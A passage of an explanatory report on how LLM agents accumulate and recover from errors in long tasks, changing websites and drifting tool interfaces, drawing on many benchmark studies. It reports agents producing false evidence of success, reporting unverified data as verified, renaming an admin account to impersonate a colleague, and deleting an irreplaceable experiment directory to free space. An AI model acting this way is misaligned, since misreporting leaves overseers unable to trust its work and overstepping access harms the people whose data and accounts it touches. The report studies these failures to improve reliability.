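Self-conditioning changes only the number of errors that follow an agent's first error, because until then the agent's history contains none. It therefore doesn't make the pᵀ formula wrong about the chance of getting through a job without a mistake. It also can't explain why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its sequences.

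Suppose the refund agent errs on 1% of steps while its history is clean and on 10% after its first error. Over 60 steps, 55% of runs are still flawless, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%. But runs that go wrong now average about 4.3 errors instead of 1.3. The extra errors don't change the success rate if any single error ruins the refund, but they may lower it a lot if the agent or a clerk could have repaired one mistake, because there are now several to find. A recorded-step test would measure only the 1% rate.

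## Whether agents notice and undo their mistakes

A mistake compounds only while the agent stays off course. The imitation-learning results measured recoverability by what an expert could repair, but a working agent usually has to recover by itself. Suppose an agent slips on 1% of steps while on course and, once off course, has a chance r of getting back at each step. Each slip then costs it about 1/r steps, unless the run ends first. These are the expected numbers of steps off course:

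| Chance of getting back at each step (r) | Task of 100 steps | Task of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 17 |
| 1% | 29 | 76 |
| 0% | 37 | 114 |

When an agent soon returns to familiar states after a mistake, that mistake adds to its total error only once, so doubling the task's length just doubles the total. When the agent recovers slowly or not at all, doubling the length multiplies the total error by 2.6 to 3.

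To get back on course, an agent must notice its mistake and undo the effects. At step 17, the refund agent might compare its spreadsheet row with the customer's message, see that 48231 is the wrong order, and look up 48213 instead. But the spreadsheet would still contain the false row, and the stranger's order would still be marked "refund in progress". To undo the mistake, the agent must correct both records and stop relying on the payment details it found under the wrong number.

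### How long a mistake stays repairable

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced how mistakes developed in 1,794 runs by programming agents. The agents combined seven 2025-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses. They worked on 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people checked every failed run and decided the final labels.

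The annotators marked the error that decided each failure, the point of no return, after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of these runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and passed the point of no return by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. The median time available for a repair was one step, though 239 runs stayed repairable for more than ten.

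In one run, an agent based on GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. No tool reported that the folder was not a repository until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to version control.

The annotators placed the point of no return at step 6 in hindsight, because the agent did not recover after it. Zhao and colleagues make clear that recovery may still have been possible. A person who saw the error message at step 23 might have moved the finished pages to the right folder.

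Of the failed runs, 82% continued for some time after the point of no return. In 24% of failed runs, the agent realised that something was wrong and changed its actions, but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble. It then spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In another 15%, the agent mainly produced false evidence that it had succeeded.

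In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, with a median recovery time of five steps. Each failed run had a decisive error, so across all runs with an error, about 27% appear to have ended in success. The errors in successful runs may have been easier to repair, so an agent's odds of recovering from any particular error may be higher or lower than this.

Zhao and colleagues also found that agents responded to a visible error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed runs, although such signals appeared about equally often in both. They conclude that recovery depends on acting on the signal. But they counted only responses before the point of no return, which failed runs often reached within a dozen steps. Successful runs never reached it, so their agents had the whole run to respond, and some of the gap must come from that extra time.

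Errors also appear in successful runs outside programming. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label every step of 1,000 runs on four benchmarks. In simulated customer service, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, of which 8%, or about one per run, were wrong, compared with 48% of steps in unsuccessful runs. The annotators also counted every later step that depended on an error as wrong until the agent corrected the error. The low share in successful runs suggests that their errors were either short-lived or had little effect on later steps.

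### What noticing contributes

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each run. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. This is close to the 27% from Zhao and colleagues' data, but both studies drew many of their runs from the same public collection, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

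The average combines very different recovery rates. After a first mistake, agents still completed about three quarters of software repairs but fewer than a fifth of terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this gap to feedback. Programming agents can run tests to see whether a repair works, while many terminal tasks have no such check. Difficulty may also contribute, because an agent is more likely to recover from a mistake on a task it finds easy.

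In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent showed no sign of noticing it. When agents did notice, an error message had usually alerted them, and they caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven. Chen and colleagues similarly report in their survey that a model's attempts to correct itself don't reliably improve its reasoning without outside information.

Noticing a mistake made surprisingly little difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software repair, agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they noticed the mistake. In terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of cases when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. An agent's remark that something has gone wrong is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will fix the problem. Noticing may still help, because the mistakes that agents notice may be more serious than the ones they miss. Rahman and colleagues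 present these results as directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

According to the step labels, agents repairing software went wrong on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. The increase probably overstates how much one error causes another, because it compares troubled runs with all the others. Of the 2,416 runs that Rahman and colleagues prepared for training a model, 55% contained no wrong step.

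Even so, the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time in software repair and 42% in terminal tasks. But about 70% of runs with a mistake still failed. An agent can take many correct steps without repairing an earlier error, because the annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time. By that standard, writing each page of the misplaced website could count as a correct step.

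About 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step labelled correct, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failure. That figure overstates how often agents forget or ignore an earlier mistake, because the annotators found no single decisive mistake in 43% of all failed runs, and those runs end on a correct step by definition.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking up Alex Turner, it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after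 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The agent had twice seen information that should have revealed the problem. To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues examined 95 other failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Most of the runs involved answering research questions. For each one, Claude read the full record and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from the main collection, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run.

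| What happened before the run failed | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the mistake appeared | 68 |
| An agent acted on the evidence | 7 |
| An agent mentioned the evidence but carried on | 19 |
| An agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 |
| An agent retried, replanned or responded in some other way | 34 |
| The response removed part of the faulty state | 4 |
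| The response removed all of the faulty state | 0 |

Evidence against the mistake was present in 72% of the runs, and the agents ignored it in 88% of those. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. One of the systems, Magentic-One, has a coordinating agent that watches for loops and often detected them. The new plans changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

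The zero in the last row is less striking than it looks because the study included only failed runs and recorded only faults that led to the failure. If an agent had completely removed such a fault, the run would probably have succeeded and dropped out of the sample, or the annotator would have recorded a different fault. In 11 runs, the annotator's fault came later than the step that human labellers had called decisive. In most of these, the agents had made a real error at the earlier step and then repaired it. The study therefore can't show how often agents repair their faults.

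A model also did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues had no second human reading to compare it with. In 59% of the 88 runs, the fault the model identified was within one step of the step a human had labelled as decisive. An annotator looking for the cause of a known failure may find the contradicting evidence more obvious than it was to the agent during the run.

In some runs, the agents never had a fair chance to recover. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent with an error. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The tasks were also sandboxed, and in 92 of the annotated runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The results therefore provide little evidence about payments or other actions with effects outside the test.

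### Long runs that derail and long runs that succeed

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides the best-known examples of agents failing to recover. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500, paying a $2 daily fee, and sending up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, but every model had runs that derailed.

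Trouble often began when an agent assumed in the morning that an order due that day had already arrived, tried to stock the machine and received an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up at message 245, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

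A full memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory first filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the day sales stopped was only weakly correlated with the day memory first filled up (0.17).

Current models do much better on *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of the test that adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The test lasts about 2,000 turns, according to a slide from its developer, Andon Labs, on the conference site AI Engineer (2026). On Andon Labs' leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finishes a simulated year with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, both starting with $500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in September. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude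 Opus 5.5 $9,235, which is less than the older Opus 5.

No model could earn this much if it usually collapsed at the first missing delivery. But a bank balance doesn't show whether an agent repaired its mistakes or made fewer of them, and an average over five or six runs can hide one that derailed. Models also have much room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year.

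Results on shorter tasks also suggest that recovery has improved. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completes 81.8% of tasks in a later version of Terminal-Bench. In Zhao and colleagues' study of older models, about 10% of all runs succeeded without any error, and 27% of runs with errors still succeeded. If Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded despite errors no more often than those models, it would have to complete about 75% of its tasks without any error to reach 81.8%. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the comparison is rough, but an improvement in both accuracy and recovery seems more likely than such a large rise in error-free runs.

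Newer agents can still leave a problem uncorrected for months in real work. Luna, an agent based on Claude, manages a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened in April and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab's staff told it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable. The policy was available throughout, but no error message prompted Luna to look for it. This is a single case, and excessive leniency may have contributed as well as forgetting.

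### What restoring a checkpoint leaves in place

A harness can save copies of an agent's state, called checkpoints, and return the agent to one of them when something goes wrong. This works well for random mistakes. If the harness returned the refund agent to step 11, the agent would probably type the order number correctly, because it had swapped the digits by accident.

A mistake that follows from the agent's plan or instructions is likely to happen again. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have started with the same fault. In ten runs, for example, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task. Wang and colleagues based these judgements on the records and didn't rerun the agents.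 Since models choose partly at random, some agents might have made a better plan on a second attempt.

The harness also has to return the agent to a point before the mistake, which may have happened several steps before the first visible sign of trouble. Finding the mistake is hard even for strong models. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to identify the first mistake in failed runs, and the best found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. Catching a failure in progress is harder still. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return.

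Rahman and colleagues got better results from Scout, a small model they trained to find mistakes. When Scout chose the best of several finished attempts at each task, success on the later version of Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method needs no checkpoint, but it works only where extra attempts do no harm, so a shop couldn't use it for sending real payments.

Restoring the agent's own state also does not undo its effects on other systems and people. The renamed chat account would keep its new name, and a customer would still have any email the agent had sent. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as a success. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in all, and the model they used as a judge rated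 75% of them irreversible.

Going back to an earlier step can even cause new damage. Suppose the refund agent pays £64 at step 30 and the harness returns the agent to step 25. Its history no longer includes the payment, so it may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request, which lets the payment service recognise a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so an identifier based on the wording may not match the earlier one.

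A harness could keep a list of completed payments outside the checkpoint and check it before sending another. That would prevent a duplicate payment, but if the first went to the wrong customer, someone would still have to ask for the money back.

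## Websites that change after the test

The kettle refund went wrong on a page that had not changed since testing. A redesign can cause the first mistake instead.

### How a change reaches the agent

Agents read web pages in several forms, and a change that is obvious in one form can be absent from another. Some agents receive a screenshot, either plain or with a numbered box around each clickable item, which researchers call a *set of marks*. Others receive the page's HTML code or its *accessibility tree*, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers, listing the page's headings, links, buttons and text.

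If the shop moves its refund button from the top of the order page to the bottom, the button may disappear from the screenshot until the agent scrolls down, but in the accessibility tree its line only moves further down. An agent that clicks by coordinates can also miss a button it has correctly identified. In examples from *AgentHijack* (2026), the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked beside its targets after the screen resolution changed.

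By contrast, a developer can rename every element in the page code or leave hidden duplicates there without changing the screenshot. An agent that reads the HTML, however, may try to click a hidden duplicate. The accessibility tree omits much of this clutter, but a button that loses its text label may also lose its name in the tree.

When a website's workflow changes, every agent is affected because the old sequence of actions stops working. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt a news site in the styles of several periods. The older versions have an ordinary search box, but one modern version requires clicking an icon first. Agents often skipped the icon and got an error.

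A pop-up can cover a button in the screenshot while the button remains in the HTML, so an agent may repeatedly try to click something it can't reach. Pages can also change while the model is choosing an action. One task in *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) has a notification that can disappear after four seconds. A click that takes 5.1 seconds succeeds if the test stops the clock while the model chooses, but fails if the clock keeps running, as it would on a real website.

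New content, such as prices and recent orders, reaches the agent as ordinary text in any of these forms. It is usually harmless, but it can change the correct answer or put another order number next to the one the agent needs.

### Frozen copies and live sites

A frozen copy of a website gives every agent the same pages, so developers can repeat a test exactly. If the copy consists of recorded pages, the agent can open only the pages that were recorded. A working replica lets the agent explore, but replicas take a lot of work to build and a lot of space to store. WebArena, a widely used set of replicas, covers only a few sites, and its copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 gigabytes.

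Frozen copies also become outdated. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, the 2023 collection of recorded web tasks, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded solutions. Redesigns caused only some of this, because tasks can also expire when a date passes.

Live sites are realistic, but testers can't hold them constant. If an agent completes fewer tasks in June than in March, either the agent or the websites may have changed. Many sites also block automated visitors. Ishmam and Marino decided against using the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old web pages, as a compromise because it limits how many requests a visitor can make, and an agent that follows a link to an unarchived page gets an error.

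Xue and colleagues built a live test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people judge every run. The developers of the agents Operator and Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier test. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator completed 61% of tasks and Browser Use 30%. An agent based on Claude 3.7 completed 56%, and the other three agents completed 28% to 31%.

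WebVoyager also uses live sites, so changes to websites don't explain this gap. But its tasks are easier, and its automatic grader often accepted false claims of success. A simple program that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The comparison shows that a high score may not carry over to other sites and tasks, but it doesn't measure how much a redesign lowers an agent's score. The scores date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents. Xue and colleagues plan to replace broken tasks with others of similar difficulty, so scores from different years will cover partly different tasks.

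Tests on live websites also need answers that stay correct. Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues (*WebLists*, 2025) tested agents on collecting data such as job openings from 50 company websites. They wrote a script that collects the correct list from each site and ran it just before the agent started. This keeps the answers current as companies post new jobs, but a redesign that changes the page code can make both the script and the agent fail.

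*Mind2Web 2* (2025) stores no correct answers for its 130 research tasks, which include choosing furniture from IKEA's current range within a budget. Each task has its own grading program, with an average of 34 yes-or-no checks. A language model extracts the names, prices and links from the agent's answer and compares them with the web pages the agent cites. If the answer fails an essential check, such as staying within the budget, that part of the task scores zero. Other checks earn partial credit.

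A review of 720 of the grader's checks found seven mistakes. In four of them, the relevant text was hidden in a collapsed section of the page, so the grader's accuracy also depends on page design. Fifty-seven of the tasks have answers that change over time, and most of the ten systems did worse on these than on the rest. Operator, which uses a browser, did about as well or better on them, as did people. Systems that relied on search services gave outdated or invented information more often. This kind of grading still works when IKEA changes its prices, but it doesn't show whether a lower score comes from a worse agent or a harder website.

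### Six versions of the same three sites

To measure the effect of a redesign, Ishmam and Marino changed the designs of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop while holding everything else fixed. They built six versions of each site, five modelled on designs from about 2000 to 2025 and one with a plain interface. All six contain the same data, and they set the same 231 goals on each, such as comparing two articles or ordering a product. They used 128 goals for training and 103 for testing, with three runs per goal and a limit of 30 steps.

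Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model that can read images, completed as few as 2.6% of test goals (on version 1) and as many as 21.4% (on version 4) when it worked from marked screenshots. Its success rate varied less when it read HTML (20.4% to 27.8%) or the accessibility tree (19.4% to 27.5%). The designs evidently differ more in appearance than in code. In version 1 of the encyclopedia, for example, the search box is at the bottom of the page. Several models, especially those working from images, never found it and clicked at random on items that did nothing.

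People completed 97.1% of the goals on each of the six versions, so the old designs didn't make the goals impossible. The figures are identical partly because participants tried each goal on one version and repeated only the failed and harder goals on all six.

Ishmam and Marino then trained Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, by behaviour cloning on runs from one version or several. These are its success rates when reading the accessibility tree:

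| Training data | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 raised success on that version by only one percentage point, or about three runs out of 309. It cut success on version 5 almost in half compared with the untrained model. A developer who tested only on version 1 would have seen a slight improvement and missed the drop on version 5. The model trained on five versions did better on all of them, and also on version 6, which was not in its training.

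Part of this advantage may come from the amount of data, because five versions supplied about five times as many runs as one. The training method also mattered. When Ishmam and Marino trained the model on all six versions but only on the teacher's actions, it completed 18.5% of goals, slightly fewer than the 20.4% it completed without training. Their method also trains the model on the reasoning, plans and notes that the teacher wrote at each step, and with all six versions it raised success to 37.7%. The same method raised Llama-3.1 8B's success from 0.7% to 27.0%, but it slightly lowered the success of a Qwen-3 4B version already trained to reason, from 28.8% to 27.4%.

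Recording a separate demonstration on each version would take a lot of work, and a recording can't be used once the site changes, so Ishmam and Marino collected plans instead. Language models drafted a plan for each training goal, a person corrected it while using one version of the site, and GPT-5 then followed the plan on all six versions. Of the 768 runs, 757 succeeded. Correcting a plan took about 27 seconds, compared with nearly two minutes to record a single demonstration.

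They also offer a mathematical reason for training on several versions. Suppose each new design is a random draw from some pool of possible designs, and a model trains on k versions with M examples from each. With high probability, its average loss on a new version exceeds its training loss by at most

C/√(kM) + C/√k

where C depends on the range of the loss, the number of policies the model could learn and the level of confidence. If the shop records more refunds on its current site, only M grows, so only the first term shrinks. The second term shrinks only with more versions. For a language model, C is far too large for the formula to give a useful number, and a shop's next design is not a random draw from a pool, so the result only suggests which kind of data to collect.

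Retraining an agent after a redesign can also make it worse on the design it learned before. When the researchers trained a model on version 6 and then on version 1, its success on version 6 fell. A shop that retrains its agent for a new order page could have this problem if some of its pages still have the old design.

Another of their results could be due to luck. The untrained Qwen-3 4B achieved 75% of goals on at least one version and failed them on at least one other, and they attribute such failures to the version. But if every attempt had a 20% chance of success regardless of the version, and the agent tried each goal once per version, 74% of goals would show this pattern.

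The researchers used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters because they needed access to the weights for training. The resulting agents succeed less than 40% of the time, too rarely for a shop to rely on them. The designs also span about 25 years, a much larger change than most agents will meet in a few months of work. On the other hand, a model may have seen old designs in its training data, but it won't have seen next month's design.

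### Stronger models on disturbed pages

Two studies tested more capable models on deliberately disturbed pages. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and gave each model both screenshots and HTML. The table shows the share of checkpoints that the agents passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
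|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed site | 55.5% | 55.0% | 59.3% |
| Moved, resized and rotated elements | 49.1% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| Cluttered page code | 49.6% | 51.5% | 55.2% |
| Pop-ups | 39.8% | 42.3% | 49.0% |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, and the page explains this | 29.0% | 39.0% | 39.4% |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, with no explanation | 23.4% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

The new rule for clicking disrupted the models much more than changes to the sites' appearance or code. People passed every checkpoint in every condition, taking 7 to 10 steps on average. The three models averaged 50 to 66 steps even on the unmodified sites, and GPT-5.2 averaged 96 of the 100 allowed when a site required double clicks without explanation. These changes are cruder than a normal redesign, since few shops rotate their buttons or stop single clicks from working. But the result suggests that a new refund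 procedure is more likely to disrupt an agent than a new colour scheme.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five web agents, four running GPT-5.5 and one running Claude Opus 4.8, on clean pages and on versions with pop-ups, delays, misleading labels and other common disturbances. A task counted as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The disturbances lowered every agent's completion rate, by between 13.8% and 42.9% of its original value. The best agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, while another agent also using GPT-5.5 fell from 31.3% to 17.9%, so the harness made a large difference. The share of the Claude agent's runs without an unsafe action or consequence also fell, from 98.6% to 78.6%.

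Across all the agents, including two for phones, timing disturbances lowered completion the most (35%) and visual ones the least (16%). Even when an agent completed a task on both the clean and the disturbed page, it took very different routes. Turning the record of one run into the other required edits equal to about 81% of the clean run's length. Two clean runs would also differ, so the disturbances account for only part of that figure. Each run was limited to ten steps, which left little time for an early error to grow and meant that an agent could fail just because closing a pop-up took a step it needed.

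Changes to software can also help agents. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave two models the same tasks on four releases of six desktop applications. In every application, both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 33% to 65%, partly because newer releases let it do in one operation what used to take many. The agents controlled the applications through code, so these results don't show how they would handle a button that has moved on the screen.

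### A moved button in the refund job

On the shop's old order page, the first button marks an order "refund in progress". Suppose a redesign puts a "Send replacement" button there and moves the refund button into a menu. The agent has already processed 20 refunds in the same session, so its history contains 20 clicks on the first button. At step 16 of the kettle refund, it clicks the first button again, and the page shows "Request received for order 48213".

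The redesign caused only that click. The agent then writes "refund in progress" in the spreadsheet, sends the £64 and emails the customer to confirm. When it returns to the order page at step 40, it sees "awaiting dispatch". Its own spreadsheet and email indicate a normal refund, so it decides the customer must have ordered another kettle and closes the case. The customer receives both the money and a free kettle.

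A redesign can add more errors to a task when the agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Suppose, as before, that the agent errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 10% afterward. If the redesign raises the error rate at step 16 to 30%, the expected number of errors in a 60-step refund rises from about 1.9 to 3.0. If earlier errors had no effect on later ones, the same redesign would raise the number from 0.6 to only 0.9. The redesign therefore adds nearly four times as many errors in the first case. These rates are invented, and the true size of the effect depends on how often the agent detects the new button and goes back.

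No study appears to have measured this interaction, though several have recorded behaviour that fits it. In one *AgentHijack* example, the test minimised a window and the agent wrongly concluded that its own action had closed it. Ishmam and Marino report that stuck agents tended to take redundant or irrelevant actions until they reached the 30-step limit. In Online-Mind2Web, three of the six agents took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, which Xue and colleagues attribute mainly to repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups. But an agent may also repeat itself because the new page is hard to use at every step, and harder tasks take longer and fail more often.

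Researchers could separate these causes by running the same agent on an old and a new version of a site. In half the runs on each version, they would correct every mistake as soon as it happens, both in the agent's history and on the site. If the redesign adds more new mistakes in the uncorrected runs than in the corrected ones, the difference comes from the agent's reaction to its own errors. The sites that Ishmam and Marino built would suit this experiment because the data and goals are the same in every version.

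## Tools and interfaces that change after the test

The refund agent also calls tools directly, and the tools' developers can change them as freely as web designers change pages. These changes can be harder to spot because the agent never sees a tool's code. *Interface drift* is any change after testing to the names, parameters, descriptions or behaviour of the tools an agent calls.

### How an agent learns about a tool

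Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes the process. The harness requests a list of tools from the server and gives the model each tool's name, description and schema, which sets out the parameters the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model writes its name and the arguments, and the harness sends this call to whichever program currently handles that name.

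Suppose the shop's payment tool is called "issue_refund" and has a one-line description and two parameters, an order number and an amount. Its developer can change any of this text, add a second tool with a similar description, or rewrite the tool's code without changing the text. The call doesn't show which version of the tool the model read about. MCP programs exchange a version number when they connect, but that number is for the protocol, not the tool.

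### Errors an agent can see and errors it can't

If the developer renames "amount" to "refund_amount", the agent's next call fails with an error about an unknown parameter. The agent can correct the name and try again. But suppose the developer keeps the name and changes the unit from pounds to pence. The agent's call for 64 succeeds, and the customer receives 64p. The agent then writes £64 in the spreadsheet, emails a confirmation and closes the case.

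The mistyped order number affected one refund, but the change to pence makes every refund wrong until someone notices. In a session of 40 refunds, all 40 customers receive a hundredth of what the shop owes them. The agent's failure rate in earlier tests does not predict this, because the failures are no longer independent.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice the two kinds of fault. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, worked on 24 tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In four fifths of the 1,920 trials, the test software was set to interfere with one tool call.

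| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 27% | 63% |
| Timed out | 92% | 60% |
| Was no longer available | 91% | 40% |
| Rejected a parameter name | 91% | 59% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 59% | 60% |

Agents sometimes reported a problem even when the tool had worked, so some of the 59% probably had nothing to do with the wrong value. Telling two of the models to check every result did not help. They noticed 61% of wrong values without the instruction and 60% with it.

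Wrong values may be less harmless than they look in the last column, because they changed only what the agent read and left the environment intact. Each fault also happened just once, so an agent could recover from the rejected parameter by repeating the same call, whereas a real change persists.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap with other models. Agents passed about nine in ten tests where a tool failed to run properly, but only about half of those where it returned bad data.

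In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how a silent error affects the final answer by changing one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. A run was scored as wrong unless the agent later made the correct call. Across seven mostly older models, the share of wrong runs rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error message, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. Because of the scoring rule, these increases mainly reflect agents failing to notice and repair the first error, rather than making new ones.

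Silent changes therefore contribute to long chains of mistakes. An agent that gets an error message has a good chance of recovering at the next step, but a plausible result gives it no reason to check for a problem. It may continue until a later result contradicts the earlier one, and in some runs that never happens. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two test runs with the same inserted fault can differ in whether such a contradiction appears, so they don't give the agent the same chance to recover. The refund agent would learn of the 64p payment only if it checked the payment record.

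### How quickly tool servers change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 1,869 projects offering remote MCP servers on the hosting platform Smithery and tested the servers weekly for three months. The share of servers they could reach fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They attribute the decline mainly to failed deployments after incompatible changes. Their count gives every server equal weight, so abandoned hobby projects may account for much of the decline.

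A study of the published versions of 515 servers, about 18 versions per server on average, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1% by the latest versions. In total, 54.6% of the initial tools had been modified or removed. The servers' histories differ in length, so this figure can't be converted to a monthly rate.

To test how agents cope, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 servers in up to five rounds, with one change per round. It had to keep the original functions working. The 11 kinds of change came from the patterns in real version histories:

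- Four affect whole tools: adding one, replacing one, removing one, or adapting existing tools to work together.
- Four affect parameters: adding options, changing the permitted values, removing parameters, or restructuring them.
- Three affect descriptions: rewriting the tool's, its parameters', or both.

Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original and changed servers. Another language model graded how fully each run met the request, from 1 to 10.

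| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 |

The grade fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 5.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had started at almost the same level. Adding a tool lowered the grade most, by 0.96 points on average. Adapting tools to work together lowered it by 0.90 points, and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, while replacing a tool or removing parameters raised it slightly.

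The models' planning and reasoning errors each rose by roughly a third, but they made few additional formatting errors. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original ticket tool, which accepted city names, the agent got a perfect grade. The new description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched between just one pair of stations, and missed the other trains. Its grade dropped to 5, although every call was valid.

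These results may understate the problem for a working agent. Each test run started fresh with the current tool descriptions, so no agent had learned the old version or had a history full of old calls. The study therefore comes closer to measuring whether the changed tools are harder to use than whether an agent notices a change. However, the choice of tasks may exaggerate the fall, because the researchers kept only tasks they had judged solvable with the original tools.

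Grades fell by similar amounts in a check on 50 real earlier versions of the servers, by 12.3% for GPT-5.4 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. But this check moved from current servers to older ones, which may lack features the tasks need. The falls confirm that a mismatch between task and tools lowers the grade, but they don't show that updating the tools does.

The tasks were also short, averaging 4.37 tool calls, so the study doesn't measure how a changed tool affects a long run, such as a 60-step refund.

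### Repairing calls that no longer fit

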